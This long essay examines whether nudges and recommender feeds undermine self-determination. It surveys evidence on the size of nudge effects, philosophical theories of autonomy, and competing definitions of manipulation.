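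The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is always an inner self to judge a person's choices. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that behavioural economists picture each person as a rational agent with orderly preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. On this view, a planner has to work out what the inner agent wants. But a diner might take cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is, knowing how both taste and how they affect her weight. The display changed her appetite, but she made no error of logic that a planner could correct. Even if someone removed every flaw in her reasoning, she might still want whichever dish was nearer. *Libertarian Paternalism*, a list of criticisms on socialscience.international, includes an interview with Sugden under the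 complaint that libertarian paternalists haven't explained how to find the "true preferences" towards which they would steer people.

Sugden could have taken much of his evidence from his opponents, Sunstein and Thaler. They write that, where the order of the dishes has a significant effect, customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They also describe a study that asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risk of dying on the road. Some participants first saw the figure £25 and others £75. For one reduction in risk, the *most* the first group would pay was £149, while the *least* the second group would definitely pay was £232. A planner could not easily tell which figure to treat as people's own judgement.

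The less settled people's preferences are, the more the way options are arranged influences them, and the less a planner can use those preferences to judge which arrangement is best.

Sunstein replied in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018) by distinguishing three kinds of cases. Often people already know what they want and need help getting it, as a driver does from a satnav. Many others acknowledge that they have a self-control problem. Sunstein thinks these two groups cover many cases, but he concedes that a third is harder. In it, people would be content with either outcome, or the nudge itself produces the preference that leads them to approve of it later. He says the "as judged by themselves" standard does not give a single answer in these cases, so planners may have to ask directly what promotes welfare, or look at what informed people actively choose.

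There is good evidence that the easier cases exist. In a study by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees brought in their pension statements and rated the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios, including their own and the median choice of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own to the median, so a default based on the median could plausibly have served most of them by their own judgement. People who set binding limits on their screen time in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment also made their second-order preferences clear. Sugden is more sceptical about self-control. In *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged Towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017), he argued that wishing to be thinner is very different from wanting the canteen to intervene.

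For the harder cases, the 2003 papers suggest some substitutes for a direct test of welfare. A planner could copy what most people pick when they have to choose, or could favour the rule from which fewest people opt out. These two methods can give very different results, as the 3 per cent contribution rate shows. It does well on opt-outs because most workers stuck with it once it was the default, but almost nobody had chosen it before. The number of opt-outs partly reflects inertia, which is the reason defaults need justifying.

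The woman whose feed turned her into a committed activist belongs in this harder group, since she might have been just as content with her old life if it had continued. We therefore can't use the standard "as judged by themselves" to evaluate what happened to her, and Sunstein's fallback of asking what promotes welfare leaves out her interest in forming her own wants.

### The publicity principle

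Thaler and Sunstein take a safeguard from the philosopher John Rawls, which they call the *publicity principle*. It says that a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. They think companies should follow the principle too. An employer can easily tell staff that it enrols them in a savings plan automatically because many people mean to save but never start. Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal messages, even in a good cause, because people could not guard against them.

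According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-regulation, telling people about a nudge generally does not make them less susceptible to it, but it does matter whether they already wanted the option. The evidence on disclosure may be narrower than this suggests, since Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, call for more diversity in research on the subject.

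The principle doesn't require officials to announce a nudge at the moment of choice, or even to tell citizens about the policy, as long as they are willing to defend it. Publishing a policy isn't enough to satisfy the principle, though. X publishes the weights in its ranking formula, but to meet Thaler and Sunstein's standard, the company would also have to be ready to explain to users why a predicted reply should count ten times as much as a predicted like. Whether a nudge could pass this test and still be manipulative depends on what counts as manipulation.

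### How large are the effects?

For years, published research suggested that nudges were surprisingly powerful. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Here *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, 0.43 would be a gain of about six and a half points.

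But journals and researchers prefer positive results. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its effect looks large, so if the studies that fail to reach it go unpublished, the small studies that appear in print will overestimate the effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of this bias. The effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations, equivalent to about half an IQ point.

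The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero, so they neither established an average effect nor ruled one out. For nudges that provide information, there was strong evidence that the average effect is zero. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the overall estimate rose to 0.11, with weak evidence of a real effect.

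Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same database and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They were more interested in how much the effects varied. Even assuming severe bias, the effects of individual nudges ranged about one standard deviation either side of the average. They advised against expecting large and consistent effects, but named defaults as one of the few exceptions.

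Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post that questions the corrections, points out that 91 per cent of the original estimates were positive. The correction models get an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. They may have, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Replication Index estimates the average of the positive results alone at 0.37, with a margin from 0.14 to 0.60, and expects about seven in ten of the statistically significant ones to succeed again under identical conditions. That is a fair defence of the successes, but an analysis that leaves out negative results can't show how often a new nudge will fail.

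A better way round the problem is to use a complete set of trials, including the unpublished ones. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), using the full records of two nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. The smaller figure is an increase of 8 per cent over the level without the nudge. In a mailing to 1,000 people, that would mean roughly 175 responding without the nudge and 14 more with it.

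The academic figure of 8.7 points depends partly on a few papers with striking results. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found that it drops to 6.4 when one study is removed. In that study, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently tripled the organic share. The units mostly tested letters, emails and reminders and hardly ever changed a default, so their figure of 1.4 points is a good guide to the effect of a better-worded tax letter but not to that of automatic enrolment.

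More recent syntheses cover far more studies but have done little to settle the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people, and found an average effect size of 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29, and another gave almost exactly zero. Structural nudges had a larger average effect than informational ones (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference could have been due to chance. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers financial incentives and training in decision skills as well as nudges. Its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, which is small but clearly above zero.

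The effects of nudges vary so much that an average is little help in planning a particular one. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a review of nudges that prompt clinicians to ask seriously ill patients what they want from treatment, found that the nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation on average. But the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by 46.

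### Do the effects last?

The effects of many nudges fade. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, combined studies of environmental nudges and found significant effects up to 60 days after the nudge, but increasingly uneven results after that. Home energy reports, which compare a household's consumption with its neighbours', have longer-lasting effects. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, these effects shrink by 10 to 20 per cent a year once the reports stop.

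The effect of a default on savings also shrinks over a career, even though an enrolled worker has nothing further to do. Thaler and Sunstein noted in 2003 that, where employers match contributions, most workers eventually join whether or not enrolment is automatic, so part of the jump in participation from 49 to 86 per cent came from workers joining sooner. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues followed nine company plans and took into account that people change jobs, often before they are entitled to the employer's full contribution, and that many withdraw their money when they leave. They found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6 per cent of income, and that automatic yearly increases added another 0.3 per cent. Choi had helped to produce some of the early evidence for automatic enrolment, so the result is harder to dismiss as the work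 of a sceptic.

### Small effects and the fear for autonomy

Dung rejects the "decreased harm objection", the view that nudges are no cause for concern if they typically have little effect. He argues that as nudges get weaker, their benefits shrink in proportion, but the moral case against them shrinks more slowly. A nudge that is ten times as effective as another is not obviously ten times as wrong. A government that hides what it is doing is no more open if the nudge fails, and trying to impose values on citizens seems disrespectful even if they ignore the attempt.

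These points are mostly about how the nudger behaves. Self-determination concerns whether people direct their own lives, and a letter that has no effect leaves them directing their lives as before. On this narrower question, the evidence about a great many nudges is reassuring. It counts against the idea that officials control the public through small design choices such as fonts.

Still, a nudge with a small average effect doesn't affect everyone equally. In the mailing to 1,000 people, 14 act differently because of the letter and the other 986 act as they would have anyway. For those 14, it matters how the letter changed their behavior. If it reminded them of a bill they had meant to pay, it helped them do what they already wanted to do. The finding that nudges work mainly on people who already wanted the option suggests that this is common.

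The 3 per cent savers are harder to fit into that picture, since so few workers had shown any sign of wanting that rate. Defaults have the largest effects of any nudge, and Sunstein and Thaler themselves say they are especially likely to stick when people have no clear view. A large effect may therefore mean that the default overrode what people wanted, or that they did not yet want anything in particular.

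## What self-determination requires

Hardly any workers had chosen to save 3 per cent of their pay before it became the default. Whether the default interfered with their self-determination depends on what makes a want someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, which covers abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that the wants a person acts on are really hers. Philosophers disagree mostly about authenticity. A person can lack autonomy in only one area, like an addicted smoker who runs the rest of his life well. Because people tie moral responsibility and protection from paternalism to autonomy, a plausible account has to count most adults as autonomous.

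### Acting on desires one endorses

Harry Frankfurt's answer starts from second-order preferences. A person may want a particular desire to move her to act, which he calls a second-order volition. On the *hierarchical account*, she acts autonomously when she is moved by a desire she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt offered this as a theory of free will, and Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view of autonomy.

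The bedtime case fits this account best. The woman wants to see the next clip but also wants not to act on that desire, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But an addict may be unable to resist a craving, whereas she could probably have put the phone down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that weak-willed people still decide what they do, even when they think they are deciding badly. She has lost some control over her evening, but she still decides how to spend it.

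The worker with the automatic pension is harder to classify, because she didn't act on any desire. The default gives her what she endorses if she had been meaning to save, and conflicts with nothing if she had no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and asked only that they be able to question whether they do, an ability the default doesn't affect.

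The activist in the changed-taste case is glad that she cares about politics, so on Frankfurt's account she is autonomous. His willing addict is autonomous too. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, this addict would do whatever it took to get the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt accepted such results. Writing about moral responsibility, he said that when someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

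Critics reply that the endorsement may be no more authentic than the desire. If a second-order desire must be endorsed by a third-order one, the third-order desire needs endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress with the idea of a decisive commitment and later with "satisfaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction does stop the regress, but a sufficiently thorough influence would also leave a person satisfied in this sense.

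### Accepting how a desire arose

Frankfurt hinted at a different approach in his early work. Course notes from Pomona College quote his remark that people can feel unfree when they realise that the match between their will and their second-order volitions is "only a happy chance". John Christman made the origin of a desire central. On his *historical account*, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. His later test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history, meaning that she would judge it badly or recoil from it. She must also be competent, and nothing may prevent her from reflecting.

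Christman's test is hypothetical, so people can pass it without knowing where their wants came from. If the employer told the worker that it enrols everyone because people put off filling in forms, she probably wouldn't mind, and her saving would pass the test. She might be more annoyed to learn that it chose 3 per cent because that was cheap. The woman who missed her bedtime already rejects her desire for another clip, and learning how autoplay works is unlikely to change her mind.

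The activist's case depends on how she would react to learning how she came to support the cause. She might learn that her feed ranked political clips highly because they kept her watching, and still think the cause is just. Christman would then have no objection. But she might feel that someone had manipulated her for advertising money, and no longer see the cause as her own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Paul Benson's objection, which concerns a successful eighteen-year-old student. She spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that her worth depends on it. Benson thinks she would not have resisted this idea even if she had been aware of acquiring it. When she considers whether she minds how she acquired the idea, she relies on the idea itself to decide.

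### Options and reasons

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a woman alone on an island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her. However well she thinks, every decision she makes has to be about survival. He also imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only such things as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A feed with millions of clips could be more like the pit than it seems, because trivial options don't amount to an adequate range, however many there are.

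Raz's test is about a person's circumstances, while theories of *reasons-responsiveness* are about whether her motives would change if she had good reason to change them. The two approaches complement each other, because options are of little use to someone who can't respond to the reasons for choosing one of them.

Automatic enrolment preserves the worker's options, since she can leave at any time, but her staying may not be a response to reasons. A worker who never opens her post would stay even if the fund charged outrageous fees. The woman watching videos keeps watching even though she knows she has a good reason to stop. She would stop for a fire alarm, though, so whether she counts as responsive depends on how wide a range of reasons the theory requires her to respond to. The activist's autonomy depends on whether she would reconsider if the evidence turned against her cause, and whether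 she would ever come across that evidence. If a year of one-sided clips has made her unable to take an opponent's argument seriously, she has lost some autonomy, even if she is happy.

Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends an account based on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. However, someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and such a theory could class a person as lacking autonomy because she can't see the point of values that the theorist holds. It also risks confusing governing oneself with governing oneself well. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who is too jealous to weigh the evidence of his wife's innocence but still seems to govern himself when he kills her.

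### Standing among other people

Nearly everyone accepts that people learn to run their own lives with help from parents, teachers and friends. Stronger versions of the *relational account* define autonomy partly in terms of social conditions. Marina Oshana holds that a person is autonomous only if she has real power and authority over the central matters of her life. On her view, even a contented serf lacks autonomy, because his lord controls those matters. The serf's condition is close to domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will.

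Other relational theorists focus on how people treat one another. Benson describes a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a doctor, regards her temperament as an illness. She trusts him and medicine, so she comes to believe she is incompetent. She can still reason, but she no longer thinks her judgement is worth acting on. Andrea Westlund sees autonomy as a readiness to answer for one's commitments when others challenge them, even if the challenge doesn't succeed.

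The pension default hardly affects the worker's standing, especially if she can ask her employer to justify it. Oshana's test applies to a whole life, so one late night barely matters, but it would matter if the woman could neither adjust the feed nor leave it without losing touch with her friends. The activist might have gained autonomy, in Westlund's sense, if she went to political meetings where she had to defend her views, but she would have lost some if she had learned through politics to block anyone who disagreed.

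### When the influence also produces the approval

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. It differs from learning because it happens unconsciously, to spare the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who regarded her husband's violence as painful but part of a woman's lot.

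The woman in the bedtime case might likewise decide, after months of failing to be asleep by eleven, that she was never an early sleeper and that late-night videos are one of life's pleasures. Her first- and second-order preferences would then agree. On the hierarchical account, she would have regained her autonomy, although the platform had changed only what she hoped for. A company could bring her preferences into agreement either by switching off autoplay or by leaving it on until she gave up trying to sleep earlier.

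In Alfred Mele's cases, a person's values change suddenly rather than gradually. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. A review of his 2019 book, *Alfred R. Mele, Manipulated Agents. A Window to Moral Responsibility*, recounts a version in which neuroscientists give Sally the same values as Chuck, and each murders someone. Mele holds Chuck responsible but not Sally. Since nothing in their minds at the time distinguishes them, he concludes that the difference in responsibility must come from their histories.

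Mele's subject is moral responsibility, but the cases put the same pressure on theories of autonomy. He proposes that a person isn't responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she wasn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed them.
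4. Because of the change, she either can't bring herself to refrain or could refrain only by drawing on values that the manipulators gave her.

The activist meets almost none of these conditions. Her feed influenced her over a year, she opened it herself every day, and she began with no interest in politics rather than with values that ruled it out. She may still have lost something, because Mele describes one way of losing responsibility and there may be others. But it is hard to extend his conditions to slow changes that people half choose without also covering ordinary education.

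Mele also describes Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons reverse this belief overnight, and in the morning Phil goes to help build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him credit. An implanted attitude seems to matter less when the person already held the values behind the action. If the activist had always hated unfairness, her feed may have given her a new way to act on that concern.

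Christman could try to detect the loss by asking what the activist would have thought of her present views a year earlier, before the feed had affected her standards. She might well have been appalled. But many people would once have been appalled by the religion they now practise or the children they now adore, so this test would count a great deal of ordinary growth as a loss. *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) argues that none of the main theories explains what is wrong with certain subtle kinds of indoctrination, and proposes another addition to the historical account, a condition about people's emotional state and emotional dependence. This would help if the activist feared losing all her new friends by changing her mind, but not if she had come to her views alone and in good spirits.

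The relational and reasons-based accounts can identify a loss that the person herself would deny. Respect for autonomy protects people from paternalism, and Serene Khader warns in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that a theory that makes autonomy depend on good social conditions can remove that protection from people who are already oppressed. A government that followed such a theory might feel justified in overruling Vasanti's choices because her husband had mistreated her.

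A modest version of the reasons-based account avoids the worst of this. The test is whether the influence has weakened the person's ability to reconsider, regardless of whether her new wants are good. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes someone who can always opt out of an algorithm's guidance but no longer has the developed judgement to make opting out meaningful. The essay borrows from John Stuart Mill, who thought that someone without desires of his own had no more character than a steam engine. Whether a particular feed weakens people's judgement in this way is a factual question, and the answer could differ between two equally contented activists. On the modest version, there is nothing wrong with an influence that changes what a person wants but leaves her judgement as good as before. I think that is right, although anyone who believes that people have a claim to the particular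 self they started with will disagree.

If a recommender system has helped to create a preference, satisfying that preference is weak evidence that the system has served the user well. This is a problem for platforms that defend their recommendations as giving people what they want. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the usual appeal to satisfying users' preferences and argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

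### No untouched self

Many people find this worry naive, because parents, schools and advertisements shaped everyone's wants long before feeds existed. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, calls absolute self-sovereignty a fantasy. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and indoctrination*, considers a more general form of the challenge, which opponents put to philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism. If people can be free even though natural forces made them what they are, why should it matter who or what shaped them?

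The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks autonomy requires a self that made itself from nothing, since even the language in which people examine their wants comes from others. But none of the four accounts requires such a self. Will Kymlicka replies that people can question their commitments one at a time, relying on the rest as they do. Christman adds that unchosen features such as a native language don't reduce autonomy unless the person feels alienated from them and can't change them.

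Sofia Bonicalzi asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* whether automated recommendations undermine autonomy or are just the online equivalent of word of mouth. Those who think a feed's influence differs from a parent's or a friend's usually point to the influencer's purpose, people's chances of challenging the influence, or how much each side knows about the other.

Good parents want their children to do well and eventually manage without them, while a platform funded by advertising seeks people's time. This difference justifies distrust of the platform, but it doesn't show whether the resulting wants are a person's own. If a kindly librarian and a greedy company gave the activist the same articles in the same order, she would end up with the same convictions, held for the same reasons. Some parents also act for their own benefit, as television advertisers always have. Purpose matters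 mostly when things go wrong. The librarian would stop if she saw that the reading was making the activist miserable, but a company that measures only viewing time might not notice.

Being able to challenge an influence matters more directly for autonomy, because argument is one of the main ways people revise what they want. A teenager can ask her parents to explain their rules and compare them with those of her friends' parents. Television viewers saw the same advertisements and could laugh at them together. Social media users usually aren't told why they see particular posts, and they rarely see one another's feeds. Still, a small child can't dispute the religion she grows up in, some villages punish dissent more harshly than any app does, and many people first hear their upbringing criticised on the internet. The relevant distinction is therefore between influences people can challenge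 and those they can't, and both groups include some feeds and some families.

A platform may also hold years of records about a user who knows almost nothing about how it ranks her posts. Parents know their children intimately too, but their children also know them. This inequality alone proves little, since doctors know far more than their patients, and companies with enormous stores of data often struggle to sell their products. It does more damage when the better-informed side has conflicting aims and the other side cannot question them, so this reply depends heavily on the other two.

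### How a recommender can help people understand themselves

In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown accepts that other people help to make us who we are. Friends' advice steers people towards careers and partners, and he thinks it often helps them to be authentic. His account of authenticity has two parts. *Volitional alignment* is Frankfurt's idea that people should act on desires they endorse. *Self-understanding* means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form suitable ones.

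Brown argues that recommenders damage volitional alignment by treating clicks and viewing time as signs of what users want. But recommenders can also improve self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and rarely thinks about his attraction to men. Hao notices a lot of LGBTQ+ content in his feed, infers that his behavior resembles that of other people who see it, and begins to explore that attraction. The BBC journalist Ellie House had a similar experience.

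The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. His example is an Amazon wristband that infers its wearer's mood from her voice. In Doyle's view, a wearer who says she is angry only on the basis of the band's reading is letting it settle a question she should settle herself. Brown replies that Hao doesn't defer to his feed in this way, because it prompts him to ask a question that he then answers himself. Brown also sees nothing irrational in learning from people who resemble oneself, as someone might before deciding whether to have a child.

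However, the resemblance may be imaginary. Hao's feed might reflect the neighbourhood he lives in, and a recommender can group people by whether they recently bought a novelty sweater. Farah, the progressive Muslim in Brown's other example, tries to overcome a conservative streak that she may not have. She endorses her new life, so Frankfurt would find nothing wrong, but Brown can point to her false belief about herself without judging how she lives. Brown's account helps less with the activist, who may understand herself well.

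Brown wants recommenders to give users more control and to explain their choices. "People like you watched this" is too vague, because Hao needs to know whether "like you" refers to his behaviour or his address. The two improvements can conflict. If House had specified all her playlists in advance, she would probably never have asked for the one that made her think. Brown suggests that a system could show users what kind of content they often engage with and let them choose whether to see more of it. That would preserve some surprises, but engineers can't yet explain the most complex recommenders in terms users would understand. One journalist's story and two invented characters show that recommenders can help people understand themselves, but not how often this happens.

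### Zuboff's fifth premise

Zuboff's fifth premise is that self-determination requires awareness and the power to commit oneself to a future. The second requirement has wide support. Frankfurt wants people to be moved by the desires they endorse, and some philosophers in his tradition add that long-term plans help to make an action the person's own. Raz's man in the pit has nothing worth committing himself to, and Oshana's serf can make commitments but can keep them only if his lord allows it. The premise needs qualifying, however, because people can also exercise autonomy by abandoning a plan. A woman who planned to go to bed early, for example, still exercises autonomy if she decides at half past ten that a film is worth a late night.

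Awareness of a desire's origin has much less support as a requirement. Frankfurt thinks the origin of a desire is irrelevant, and Christman asks only how a person would feel if she learned it. The serf may fully understand his position without becoming any more autonomous. On reasons-responsiveness accounts, awareness helps because people find it hard to weigh reasons against an influence they haven't noticed. But hardly anyone knows where most of their wants came from, so if awareness were strictly required, almost no adults would be autonomous.

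The historical account suggests a better version of the premise, that self-determination requires people to be able to act on commitments they endorse and to have desires they would not reject on learning how they arose. Under this version, Zuboff cannot infer lost autonomy from hidden influence alone. She also needs evidence that users would object if they knew how companies were influencing them. Many people set binding limits on their own screen time, which is some evidence of this, but only for habits they already wanted to break.

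## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

According to Zuboff's fourth premise, companies change people's behaviour without their awareness. Many people would call that manipulation. The word is normally a criticism, meaning influence by a wrongful method that is neither force nor honest persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what that method is, partly because the familiar examples are so different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement. Gaslighting depends on the victim not noticing it, but nagging is done openly.

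### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making. One of their cases is advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. For example, a girl might see an advert for a beauty product just when her activity suggests that she feels low. She would notice the advert but not know why it appeared then, so she couldn't allow for the timing when deciding whether to buy.

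The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since persuaders argue openly and robbers threaten openly. But it does not make clear what has to be hidden. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, the objective must be hidden. A video feed hardly meets that test, because most users know that the platform is trying to keep them watching. Almost every feed would qualify if a hidden method were enough, since few users know how the clips are ranked.

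*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes cases of manipulation that is not hidden from its target. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. His tactic is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that somebody hopes to profit from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

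A defender could call these cases pressure and reserve "manipulation" for hidden influence, but Klenk has another argument against that definition. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, and she notices. If manipulation must be hidden, he wasn't manipulating her, although he did what he would have done to a less alert customer. The definition also gives governments a reason to train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would cover the salesman, but Susser and colleagues reject that version, and it wouldn't cover Janice's father.

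### Getting around reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, whether or not the victim notices, seems either too narrow or too broad. On a strict reading, the definition would fit subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but it would exclude nearly everything on the encyclopedia's list, because most real manipulators give their victims plenty to think about. If it covers any influence that isn't a rational argument, it includes dressing up for a job interview and showing smokers pictures of diseased lungs. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people usually accept a trustworthy person's word without conscious deliberation, and nobody thinks that giving directions to a stranger is manipulative.

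Other philosophers say that manipulators *subvert* reason. According to Massimo Renzo, they turn a person's ability to respond to reasons against her. This fits Shakespeare's Iago well, since he plants a handkerchief and lets Othello reason his way to the wrong conclusion. But anyone who holds this view needs to settle whether the reasons that matter are those a person actually has or those she believes she has.

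Cass Sunstein similarly argued in 2016 that an action is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Manipulation* (2025), he treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect that capacity. An example is a free trial that becomes a paid subscription under terms in tiny print. The company doesn't lie, but it designs the offer so that customers won't think about the monthly charge.

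Adding trickery to the definition helps because it excludes a passenger who shouts "Stop!" She doesn't engage the driver's powers of reflection, but she isn't manipulating him. The addition also excludes Janice's father, who tricks nobody. And Sunstein's test requires a prior view of how much reflection a choice deserves, which is often the point in dispute. Sunstein accepts this because he doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, and he wants one that is good enough for lawmakers to use against the worst practices.

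### Trickery and mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him a false belief, unwarranted suspicion and irrational rage.

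Noggle's account also explains how people can manipulate with the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling him about recent crashes. Every report is accurate, but the friend gives the crashes far more attention than they deserve.

Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times may get it without distorting his parents' beliefs or emotions. In later work, including *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle counts such pressure as manipulation too, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. On this account, manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. But parents who decide that a quiet house is worth the price of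 a phone may not have made one.

It also matters who decides what counts as a mistake. In Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer decides. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by that test he isn't manipulating her. If the standard is objective, nobody can say whether he manipulated her until they have worked out how guilty she should have felt.

### Indifference to reasons

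Michael Klenk's own account looks at what manipulators leave out. On his definition, someone manipulates if two things are true:

1. He wants another person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring it about.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares this to Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar wants people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

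The account is strongest on a case that the others miss, which Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, borrows from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win this election, and she would use fear if it worked better. She does not bypass anyone's reason and need not cause any false beliefs, yet she seems to be manipulating the voters rather than reasoning with them.

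But the definition is broad. It covers a job applicant who chooses his suit to impress the interviewers, whether or not it tells them anything about his work. It also covers a mother who gets her toddler to put on a coat by making it a game instead of giving reasons. Klenk accepts that cases like the mother's count as manipulation, but he uses the term neutrally and thinks manipulation is often permissible, especially with young children. He also concedes that keeping the account from becoming too broad is an unsolved problem.

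So even if a feed manipulates its users in Klenk's sense, a critic has to explain why that is wrong. Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, which explains the wrong quite well. People who get their news or advice from a platform are more like voters, who rely on politicians to tell them why a policy is good, than like interviewers, who don't rely on a candidate's suit for much.

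### Do nudges manipulate?

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object mainly to nudges that exploit flaws in people's reasoning to make them choose one option over another. They argue that such nudges reduce people's control over their own deliberation, even if all the options stay open and people end up better off. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, notes that paternalistic nudges correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the same mechanisms that cause those flaws. For example, inertia stops workers from joining a pension scheme that they would like to join, and automatic enrolment relies on that inertia to keep them in the scheme.

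In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies to a related charge by arguing that nudges preserve freedom of choice and so preserve people's capacity for agency. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nudges remove options, but Hausman and Welch are worried about how people come to choose among their options.

According to Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Hausman and Welch think that if framing or inertia would have shaped a choice anyway, shaping it on purpose arguably leaves the action as much the person's own as it would have been otherwise. They consider unavoidable shaping permissible but remain wary of one person controlling another.

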